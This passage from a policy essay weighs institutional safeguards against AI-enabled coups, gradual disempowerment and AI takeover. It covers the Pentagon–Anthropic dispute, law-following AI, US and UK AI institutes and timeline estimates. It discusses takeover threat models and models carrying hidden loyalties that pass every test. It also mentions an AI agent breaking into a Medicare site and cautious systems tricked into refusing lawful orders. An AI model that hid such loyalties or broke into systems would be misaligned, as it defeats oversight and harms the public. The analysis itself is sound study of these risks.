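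Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup, and write them into contracts and the instructions that govern how models behave. They also recommend that independent experts inspect models for secret loyalties, and that several groups, including other branches of government, have access to the most capable systems and know how the leading projects are using theirs. They think the armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single model controls enough force to seize power.

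Nobody has yet used these systems for a coup, so this reasoning is untested. The safeguards seem well suited to stopping a rogue company executive or a spy, because the government has strong reasons to enforce them. They are weaker against a head of government, who often decides what military contracts require and chooses who inspects the models. To guard against that danger, a legislature would have to put the rules into law while the head of government still depended on its cooperation.

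### When nobody seizes power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a coup or any single decision to give it up. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because all three need people. Companies need workers and customers, ideas spread only if people repeat them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

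AI could take over these roles one at a time, and each step might make sense. A company that replaces its managers with AI makes better decisions, and a ministry that does the same saves money. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. When people lose influence in one area, it also becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits lobbying for favourable laws, and AI-made media could persuade voters that the laws are good for them.

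One objection is that people would have AI too. If everyone had a capable and loyal assistant, it could warn them what was happening and help them organise. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt this would be enough, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not.

That reply is stronger for competition between countries than for competition within one. Mill owners in the 1840s could each complain that shorter hours would ruin them, but the ten-hour law of 1847 applied to all their British competitors. A legislature could similarly require human decisions in courts or in the use of force without putting any company at a disadvantage to its domestic rivals. The law would not bind foreign competitors unless their governments agreed to a treaty.

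### Which institutions would still constrain anyone

| What happens | What prevents it today | What AI could remove | What might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of government uses obedient AI to seize power | Soldiers and officials who refuse | The need for their help | Separately controlled systems from several suppliers |
| An insider hides a loyalty in a widely used model | Colleagues and security services | Their ability to notice | Outside inspection and protected whistleblowers |
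| A company keeps far better AI for itself | Regulators and competitors | Their ability to keep up | Government testing and shared access |
| People lose influence step by step | Elections, strikes and the need for taxpayers | The need for people's work | Elections, and laws that reserve decisions for people |
| AI spreads faster than the state can follow | Police, courts and tax authorities | Their ability to identify who is responsible | Competent civilian agencies |

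Most plans to protect democracy include courts, but courts have no troops, so their rulings take effect only if officials obey them or others make them obey. If AI carries out a government's orders, rulings will have force only if somebody has built the system to respect them or the people who control it choose to comply. Court reform therefore does little against a coup unless the armed forces and government agencies remain willing to obey judges.

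Elections would still matter during a slow loss of influence, but they are less useful in a fast takeoff, when the next one could be years away. The way elections are run can also be a safeguard. In the United States, thousands of state and local offices share the work, so a president who wanted to control the count would have to win over or replace many separate officials. A single national AI system for counting votes might be cheaper and more accurate, but it would remove that protection.

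### Three objections to building capacity

Winter and Bullock want governments to build the ability to regulate AI before they need it, and discuss three objections about how governments might use that ability.

The first risk is overuse, since a regulator with new tools may start to see problems that call for them and intervene too early. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out, but think deliberately keeping regulators weak is short-sighted. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies, and note that most of their proposals, such as testing models and hiring experts, add to regulators' knowledge more than their power.

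This reply holds only if the supervisors can and will prevent abuse. V-Dem's score for how well Congress checks the president fell sharply in 2025, so congressional oversight is a weaker safeguard than it was when many of the agencies' powers became law. White House oversight does not help if the abuse comes from the White House.

The second objection concerns legitimacy. An agency can respond faster if it can skip public consultation or change a rule without a new law, but both leave voters with less say. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this trade-off and want to strike a balance. They argue that an unprepared government is likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as a rushed, secretive, military-style project to build advanced AI. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it does not justify every shortcut, because a legislature with several years to prepare also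 has time to consult the public.

The third objection is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies. Winter and Bullock take this objection most seriously, so they do not propose wider emergency powers. Officials might need to act within hours if terrorists were using AI to design a weapon, but a president could use the same powers against a rival. They reply that many useful measures add little to a government's ability to threaten its citizens, and they cite a dispute that began in early 2026 over a measure that would add a lot.

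### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model that the US government used on its classified networks. Anthropic's terms banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

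The government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and it limits the business that military contractors can do with the company. Anthropic challenged two versions of the label in separate courts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still let the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

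On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that is open and honest about its restrictions. Lin's ruling against the parallel label remained in effect.

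On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties filed a supporting brief. They argued that the security grounds were a pretext, because the department had announced the punishment on social media before it began any formal process (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to it. The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

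The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, because voters choose the government and nobody elected Anthropic. Anyone who worries about power concentration should be uneasy about a private veto over military policy. But the government could have avoided that veto by buying from someone else. Punishing the company as well makes other suppliers less likely to refuse orders, including illegal ones.

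The dispute gives mixed evidence on whether existing checks work. Anthropic's refusal was about as effective as General Xu's. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. Judges were willing to rule against the government, but Lin's final order came only six days before the 180-day deadline for removing Claude. In a fast takeoff, the armed forces might change suppliers several times before a court reached a final decision.

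Congress has moved slowly as well. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). An October proposal would create new reporting requirements for the military's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Rules like these would put the limits in law, where voters can influence them, and a company would no longer have to defend them in a contract negotiation.

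### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, one way to keep their power to refuse orders is to build it into the AI. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments develop tests of how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, and that legislatures then ban officials from using any system that performs badly on them. Winter had earlier written *Law-Following AI* (2025) with Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Janna Tay. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents that obey their employer even when the employer breaks the law, and think the case for law-following systems is strongest in government.

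An AI that can refuse illegal orders could be a better safeguard than people in some ways. Soldiers who fear prison or the loss of their pensions often obey illegal orders, but an AI need not have those fears. If it refused 99% of orders to fire on a parliament, it would be more dependable than most armies.

However, the proposal has several limits:

- **The law may allow the harm.** American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so an AI that followed the law perfectly might still do some of what Anthropic refused to allow. A government with a majority in the legislature can also change the law first, as Hungary's did many times after 2010.
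- **The law may be unclear.** Two courts disagreed about whether the government could label Anthropic a risk. An AI asked to enforce that label in August would have had to guess, or wait for a judge.
- **The AI may not know enough.** Someone could divide an illegal operation into tasks that each look harmless, or lie about who the targets are.
- **Its owner may change it.** Whoever can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and a model with a secret loyalty might pass every test.
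- **It may refuse lawful orders.** An enemy could try to trick a cautious system into standing down during an attack.

The greatest difficulty in preventing a coup is that the person most likely to give the illegal order may also control the AI system. The requirement would protect the public better if changing a military model needed the approval of several independent bodies and each model kept a record that auditors outside the armed forces could read. Using different suppliers would also help, since one person would then have to tamper with several models. None of this requires a general reform of the courts, but someone must have the authority to rule on legal questions raised by the AI.

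### Capacity that does not add coercive power

In the 1930s Dutch officials built one of the most complete population registers in Europe. It recorded people's religion, which seemed harmless at the time. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the register to find Jews. They murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians count the register among several reasons for the difference.

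A government that is strengthening itself before an upheaval should therefore ask what a hostile successor could do with each new capacity.

| Capacity | What it is for | What a hostile government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts for courts, auditors and legislators | Checking how agencies use AI | Very little, unless it replaces them |
| Whistleblower protection | Early warning from inside companies | Very little |
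| Testing AI models | Finding dangerous abilities | Learn which models would make good weapons |
| Reporting rules for AI companies | News of accidents and new risks | Harass a company with demands for information |
| Linked personal records | Finding people who need help | Find opponents |
| Emergency powers over AI companies | Stopping a dangerous system | Punish a company or take control of its AI |

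The first four make the state more competent and add little to its coercive power. Linked records and emergency powers need much stronger limits, such as short expiry dates and a court's approval for each use. Deleting information that an agency doesn't need is safer still, because no later government can misuse it.

It also matters who controls a new capacity. A team inside the defence ministry that tests AI models answers to the people who want to use those models. The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress and can't arrest anyone or shut anything down. If it had engineers who could inspect military AI, legislators would know more about what the armed forces were building, and the president would gain no new power over the public.

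## General reform compared with capacity built for AI

Engineers who inspect military AI for Congress are an example of capacity built for AI, while better courts or a new voting system are general reforms. Karnofsky doubted that general reforms would finish in time. He also argued, using a new voting system as his example, that the long-run effects of a general reform are very hard to foresee because the circumstances around it keep changing. This second objection would hold even if AI were a century away.

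He preferred to start with measures against the biggest risks and work back to the institutions those measures need. For example, to reduce the risk that somebody uses AI to design a virus, a government might test models before companies release them. It would then need secure computers, people who understand both biology and machine learning, and access to unreleased models. The government can find out within a year or two whether it has these things, whereas a goal as general as "better decisions by Parliament" can't be turned into a similar list of requirements.

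### How far anyone can foresee a reform's effects

American primary elections illustrate the problem. In the early 1900s, reformers in Wisconsin and elsewhere introduced them so that voters rather than party bosses would choose each party's candidates. A century later, most districts were safe for one party, so the few people who voted in that party's primary often decided who won the seat. Many reformers now want to replace party primaries because they think primary voters reward extreme candidates. Political scientists still disagree about how much primaries have driven the parties apart, even with more than a hundred years of results.

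Founders Pledge offers a partial answer in its investigation of democratic reform. It treats a reform's value roughly as

**number of ways it could help × average value of each way**

A general reform might do well on this measure even if nobody can predict which of the many ways will matter. The charity's two researchers still thought that reforms aimed at protecting future generations were probably more important than general ones. They were 68% confident, the average of one researcher's 60% and the other's 75%. But they expected those targeted reforms to lose little breadth, while a laboratory that tests AI models loses nearly all of it.

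The objection is also weaker for work that protects an existing institution, because the harm it prevents is easier to predict. It is fairly clear what happens to a health programme if a president can refuse to spend the money Congress voted for it, whereas nobody knows how Congress would behave under a new voting system in 2050.

Lead time also explains part of the difference. The effects of an office that opens next year are easier to predict than those of a reform that takes 20 years, whatever the subject. And a government may not know whether the next government will keep an AI laboratory, even when the laboratory's purpose is clear.

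### The British and American AI institutes

Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute, and it published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It now has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

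The institute tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It has published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It also measures how many months open models, which anyone can download, are behind closed ones at hacking. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and four to seven months for two more recent open models. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model.

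The institute has continued through a change of governing party and under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). On 30 November the institute published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham warned the same day that AI could outpace human control. The institute believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

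The UK's AI Security Institute can get a warning to the top of government, but it is a research body and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation increase.

The United States began almost as quickly. The Biden administration announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and named a director in February 2024. By November 2024, the institute had tested an Anthropic model jointly with its British counterpart. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with China. The center compared leading Chinese and American models for performance and censorship, and studied how attackers can hijack AI agents.

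It did this with 20 to 30 full-time staff and a total of $30 million since 2024, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The brief lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gave the center, from testing models for biological risks to helping organise a hackathon.

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

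Officials at the center, which has since changed its name again, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, quotes critics who fear that the White House or the industry could influence the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more money. It currently gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

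Watney's estimate of about $84 million a year for a fully capable center is therefore close to what Britain spends. The America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million, and OpenAI has also asked for more. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Even if the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money each year.

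Both institutes were useful within about a year, much faster than any civil service reform. No law specifically protected either one, so legal status does not explain why the British one grew and the American one struggled. Support from both main British parties may be part of the reason, though two cases are too few to tell. It is clearer that more engineers would not have solved the American center's main problems in 2026. It lacked a permanent director and independence from the White House, and both gaps are weaknesses in how the government is run.

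### Experts on call and experts for Congress

Most federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earned over $500,000. A reserve corps would partly avoid this problem by letting experts keep their private jobs. Under existing rules, the government can employ someone this way for up to 130 days a year. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve that starts at the Pentagon, with $100 million for pay and security clearances. Watney wants a similar pool of people who can move from AI companies into government and back.

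A small reserve can start quickly. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The appointments also showed the main difficulty, which is that people who own shares in an AI company have a conflict of interest when they advise the government on AI. Ethics rules can require officials to sell such shares, which puts many experts off. Academics and non-profit testers have fewer conflicts, but many have less recent experience inside the leading companies. Security clearance is another obstacle, and Watney points out that the government has no fast way to clear the foreign-born researchers who founded and staff many of these companies.

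Watney also wants Congress to have more experts of its own to explain AI to legislators and check how the executive branch uses it. One proposal would let oversight committees audit the written reasoning of government AI systems through zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A committee could, for example, confirm that a system had followed a legal rule without reading the secret files the system was working on.

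Congress used to get advice of this kind from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office advised on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. A new office would be useful no matter how late transformative AI arrived, but legislators could close it as easily as they closed the first.

### What electoral reformers got for their money

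In November 2024, voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected ranked choice voting, in which people rank the candidates and the weakest drop out one at a time. Voters in Arizona, Montana and South Dakota rejected related changes to their primaries. Missouri's voters approved a measure that banned ranked choice voting and barred non-citizens from voting. Alaska kept its ranked choice system by 743 votes out of about 320,000, and Washington, D.C., adopted ranked choice voting with 73% support.

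Supporters spent roughly $100 million on the state campaigns, an average of more than $12 million for each of the eight states where reformers proposed or defended a new system. Founders Pledge had expected $2 million to $10 million per campaign. The same $100 million would fund Watney's fully capable AI center for about 14 months.

The charity had also been 70% confident that advocates of electoral and institutional reform spent less than $100 million a year in total. The 2024 campaigns alone cost about that much, so electoral reform may be less neglected than it seemed, at least in election years.

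According to Founders Pledge, such campaigns fail mainly because politicians who won under the existing rules have little reason to change them, and because reformers disagree about what to adopt instead. In Canada, Justin Trudeau's Liberals promised to replace the voting system and won the 2015 election. They dropped the promise in 2017, saying that Canadians did not agree on an alternative.

A successful campaign for a badly designed voting system could also do harm for decades, because voting systems are hard to change. This was one reason the charity preferred research and small trials to national campaigns.

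Its two researchers disagreed about the field as a whole. One would have been excited to fund promising research or trials of reforms for future generations. The other saw only a 20% chance that this was the best cause for the charity to focus on, partly because there were so few specific projects to support. AI-specific capacity has an advantage here because a donor can campaign for something specific, such as an $84 million budget or a reserve corps, and see within a year or two whether Congress has agreed.

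But in the same investigation, the researchers also gave a reason to favour general reform if AI is near. They argued that a reform's long-term value depends on how often governments make decisions that set a society's course. If such a decision comes once a century, a campaign that brings in a better system two years sooner has only about a 2% chance of affecting one. If AI leads to ten such decisions in five years, a system in place throughout would affect all ten. Transformative AI could therefore make general reform much more valuable, provided the reform takes effect in time.

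### When specific projects depend on general rules

The Effective Altruism Forum discussion about the rule of law began in March 2025 with a post arguing that narrow projects depend on general institutions more than donors admit. For example, anyone who persuades Congress to spend more on a problem relies on the president to respect Congress's control of public money. The author, who worked at a research organisation connected with the movement but wrote in a personal capacity, was mainly interested in protecting existing norms. The post compared debates about voting systems to choosing kitchen paint while the living room is on fire.

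In August 2025 President Trump announced that he would not spend $4.9 billion that Congress had approved for foreign aid. He did this so close to the end of the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while the case continued. A future president could withhold an AI testing center's funding in the same way, even if its supporters had persuaded Congress to approve it.

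As an example with invented figures, suppose a foundation supports 20 projects that rely on money from Congress, each worth 10 units if the money arrives. If the foundation could make a president five percentage points less likely to withhold the money, that would be worth 10 units, as much as one more successful project. Other people's projects would benefit too.

Several people who replied doubted that a foundation could achieve anything like that. One thought saving a "fractured democracy" might be among the least neglected causes, though it could still include small, overlooked projects. Another cited the 2024 voting campaigns and warned that the administration might see a new one as hostile and retaliate against its funders. A third thought systemic change might be better pursued through careers than donations, because it is hard to turn money into political reform or to measure the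 results.

Others thought the movement was applying a double standard. One asked why democracy counted as intractable when nobody knew whether AI safety or the prevention of nuclear war was tractable either. Another modest suggestion was that many officials already want to make better decisions, and that the movement could help them share known methods, such as having a separate team look for flaws in a plan before the government adopts it.

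The author agreed that concrete proposals were missing, but attributed this partly to a lack of effort. By the author's rough estimate, more than 95% of the movement's work went to narrow projects, and hardly anyone had analysed whether that was right. The post argued that somebody should find out whether the balance should change, but did not claim that it should.

The failed voting campaigns are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because they tried to replace existing rules, whereas the author wanted to defend them, and institutions can decline much faster than anyone can build them. A stronger objection is that this work is not neglected. Thousands of lawyers, judges, journalists and politicians already defend Congress's powers, so an extra million dollars may change very little unless it pays for something they have overlooked. The American AI center's budget is $10 million,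 so an extra million would make a visible difference there.

### A funder that supports both

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. According to Founders Pledge, it had given the Center for Election Science about $2.5 million in total but supported almost no other work of this kind. In 2026 Watney joined Coefficient Giving as head of public policy to build a team that strengthens institutions for the transition to powerful AI. Watney also oversees a fund for economic growth and "abundance", which includes making it easier to build homes and energy projects.

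Watney justifies the combination by arguing that capable institutions have the same building blocks, including legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to carry out a plan. A government that could respond quickly to a cybersecurity weakness would probably also be better at speeding up trials of AI-designed drugs.

Some building blocks of state capacity carry over from one policy area to another. If the government hired and cleared engineers faster and bought software with less paperwork, the AI center and the drug regulator would both benefit. Contacts carry over as well. Watney gives the example of a congressional aide who works on visas one year and is essential to a science bill the next. But a specialist in drug trials cannot test an AI model for hacking skills. A country can also have one excellent agency among many poor ones, as India does.

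Governments have built AI capacity mainly by making exceptions to general rules. The British institute describes its structure as unique within the government and designed to let it operate like a startup. US agencies may skip most of the usual hiring steps for technical AI jobs until 2028. Making an exception takes months, while reforming the whole civil service takes decades, but the exception leaves the rest of the government as slow as before. It could lead to wider reform if other agencies see that it works and ask for the same freedom.

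Watney also suggests saving time by setting up technical bodies outside government and attaching them to it later if necessary. METR, a non-profit, already does similar work. A new president cannot dismiss its director, but METR has no legal power to make a company cooperate.

Watney thinks failures can spread too. A scandal over one agency's use of AI could turn the public against any attempt to make government more capable, and uncertainty about competition law could stop AI companies from agreeing on safety measures. This supports the forum post's claim that narrow projects depend on the system around them.

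The new team also weakens one argument for smaller donors to fund reform. Founders Pledge had argued that these donors might do more good by funding reform than AI safety, even if the best AI project was better, because Open Philanthropy would probably fund that project anyway. Open Philanthropy now supports work on institutions too. Watney expects the main shortage to be people with good judgement rather than money. If so, the work most in need of help may be work that a particular expert could do and nobody else would.

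### What remains if transformative AI is late

In the first section's example, the testing laboratory was worth 15 units without transformative AI and 60 with it, while the court reform was worth 30 without it and 40 with it. The laboratory is the better choice only if the chance of transformative AI is above about 43%.

The laboratory would still be useful if transformative AI arrived later than expected. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site in 2026, and governments need people who understand such systems even if AI never transforms the economy. Individual tests go out of date as models improve, but experienced testers can write new ones.

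Some AI-specific spending is designed to be useful even if the threat from AI never materialises. Britain's October package included £65 million for better disease monitoring and for treatments for the most dangerous diseases, which would also help against a natural epidemic. It also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, so it may come to depend on companies whose models another part of the government has to test.

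The lead times below are rough judgements and assume that the necessary political support exists.

| Intervention | Lead time | What it leaves behind if AI is late |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding the US AI center to about $84 million a year | 1 to 2 years | Experienced testers who can deal with faults in ordinary AI; most of today's tests will be out of date |
| A reserve corps of outside experts | 6 to 12 months | People with security clearance who can help in other technical emergencies, such as a large cyberattack |
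| Technical experts for Congress | 1 to 3 years | Better oversight of every technology, as long as Congress keeps paying for it |
| Defending Congress's control of spending | Months for each dispute, with no end date | Protection for everything Congress funds |
| Faster hiring and purchasing across the US government | 3 to 10 years | More capable agencies of every kind |
| New voting systems, state by state | 2 to 5 years for one state, 20 or more for most of the country | Possibly more broadly popular winners, until voters or legislators repeal the system |

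## Which arrival dates make institutional work count most

Expanding the American AI center would take a year or two, and reforming federal hiring might take ten. A funder choosing between them might ask which project would be ready by the likeliest arrival date for transformative AI. That can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the funder gives a 60% chance to 2027 and a 40% chance to 2035. The hiring reform would lower the risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points if AI arrived in 2027, when the work had barely begun, and by one point if AI arrived in 2035. Its expected effect is then 0.06 points from the early date and 0.4 from the later one, so the funder should judge it mainly by how it would do in 2035. (These figures are invented.)

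In a January 2026 Forethought note on short timelines, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill use "leverage" to mean the difference that work would make given a certain arrival date. They set aside how likely each date is and compare leverage if AI automates all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If this happens by 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably get there first, and most governments would hardly have adopted AI. By 2035, governments would have had years to get used to systems like today's, and China might be ahead. By 2045, the United States and China would be about equally likely to lead. Takeoff would probably be slower with a later arrival, partly because whatever makes AI hard to improve would both delay its arrival and slow its progress afterwards.

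### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Taylor and MacAskill separate two kinds of work. One reduces the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems take control from people. The other makes the future better if people stay in control, for example by preventing a coup.

**value of work against takeover = cut in the risk of takeover × value of the future without takeover**

**value of work to improve the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover**

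The value of each kind of work therefore depends on a risk that the work does not change. Preventing AI takeover is worth less if a dictator would then rule the world, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

For work against takeover, the note favours focusing on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in two to ten years. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should plan for the early end of that range. Donors should plan for the later end, because new projects could not make good use of tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. Later dates also leave more time for resources to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that pace it would have two to six times as much money and as many people in 2035 as in 2027.

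Taylor and MacAskill tentatively think that work to improve the future, which includes preventing coups, matters most if transformative AI arrives in 2045. They expect a late arrival to make AI takeover less likely, and so make improvements less likely to go to waste. More people will have worked on preventing takeover, and a slower takeoff would give them more time to use weaker, trusted AI to check stronger systems. They don't know whether people could improve the future more with a late arrival or an early one. Reformers would understand the problem better by 2045, but they would probably have less influence, especially if a government or a Chinese company ran the leading project. The preference for 2045 therefore rests on the lower chance of takeover, for which the note gives no figures.

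### The estimates factor by factor

To compare the futures that preventing an AI takeover would save, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* (Effective Altruism Forum version) places the result on a scale from 0, the future after an AI takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best one, and that any of four failures would probably rule those out.

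| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
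| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Each row assumes success in the rows above it.

**Rule by a few people.** If AI arrives in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a lead large enough to dominate the world, with a 22% risk of a coup in that case. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, with a risk of about 50% that a handful of people would end up in control. Together, these put the risk of rule by a few people at about 24%, which leaves the 76% chance of avoiding it shown in the table. If AI arrives in 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7%, but China's chance of dominance rises to 50%. Both authors therefore rate 2035 the safest of the three dates.

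**Other catastrophes** are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. The risk rises slightly with a later arrival because the world spends more years with dangerous AI before it has AI good enough to defend against it. This row hardly affects the result.

Taylor fears a hasty choice of values if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and Chinese dominance if it arrives in 2045. MacAskill's figures for good enough values are much lower because he takes seriously the possibility that only people already sympathetic to something like utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, would qualify. This difference is the main reason Taylor's results are three to five times as high as his.

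Reflection and bargaining might go wrong if people fix their values too early, fall for harmful ideas spread by AI, or fail to strike deals with those who disagree. An open society may help the best ideas win, but it may also be more exposed to manipulation. MacAskill is especially unsure of these numbers.

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. With the correction, the future after a 2035 arrival is worth 1.75 times the future after a 2045 arrival, down from 1.93. The ranking stays the same, with 2035 first for both authors.

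An arrival date of 2035 comes out about 30% ahead of 2027 on Taylor's figures and 55% ahead on MacAskill's, but nearly all of that lead comes from the last two rows. On the first two rows alone, the lead is only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Someone who mainly wants to avoid dictatorship and catastrophe, and does not share the authors' view of what makes a future nearly ideal, has little reason to prefer either date.

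Taylor and MacAskill don't put much weight on the ranking. They had expected the best futures to follow a late arrival, because a sudden one seemed chaotic, but changed their minds when they considered how much more powerful China might be by then. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on another day, could easily put 2027 first.

### The case for planning for an early date

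If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. *Timelines to what* takes this argument from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, along with the argument that plans for an early arrival can be more precise. People can guess which companies, techniques and politicians will matter in 2027, but a plan for 2045 has to allow for companies and leaders nobody has heard of. Many AI safety researchers also have influence today because they work at or with the leading companies, and Forethought expects that influence to shrink as the field gets more crowded or governments take over.

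A higher risk of disaster can be a reason to focus on late arrival dates, though it is usually a reason to focus on early ones. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from AI arriving unusually early, so that is the case to work on. If disaster is very likely, there may be a good chance of survival only if AI arrives late, and effort may achieve more in that case.

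Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from a short plan to a long one than the reverse. A team that prepares for 2027 can start something slower in 2028 if transformative AI hasn't arrived. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a movement, because nobody can rush it at the end. Slow institutional reform can't be rushed either. A government that spends five years on emergency measures and then learns that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 no longer has time for a ten-year reform.

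On balance, Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early dates somewhat stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. In Toby Ord's forecast, that date is around 2033, and the median is 2038. Delaney thinks US government policy is worth working on for almost any arrival date, while policy in China and in medium-sized countries matters more if AI arrives later.

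Greenblatt places only 15% of total "decision importance" before 2029 and 40% after 2036. *Timelines to what* then adjusts these shares for leverage, giving decisions before 2029 three times their weight and those after 2036 a third. That raises the share before 2029 to 44% and leaves 24% for 2029 to 2032, 19% for 2033 to 2036 and 13% for later years.

The essay applies this to a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. On Greenblatt's unadjusted spread, taking the degree scores 63 and starting work immediately scores 60. After the adjustment, the degree scores 61 and starting immediately scores 87.

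The same trade-off between early and late years applies to a ten-year reform. If it starts in January 2027 and progresses steadily, it will be about two thirds complete when the decisions are made, averaged over Greenblatt's unadjusted spread. With the leverage weights, the average drops to about 42%.

Those weights are very rough and, by the essay's own account, may be completely wrong. They come from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. The essay also gives the extra weight to early decisions, although the arguments for extra leverage concern worlds where AI arrives early. If AI arrives in 2028, many important decisions may still come in the 2030s, when much more of the reform would be in place, so 42% is probably too low.

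### Where institutional work belongs

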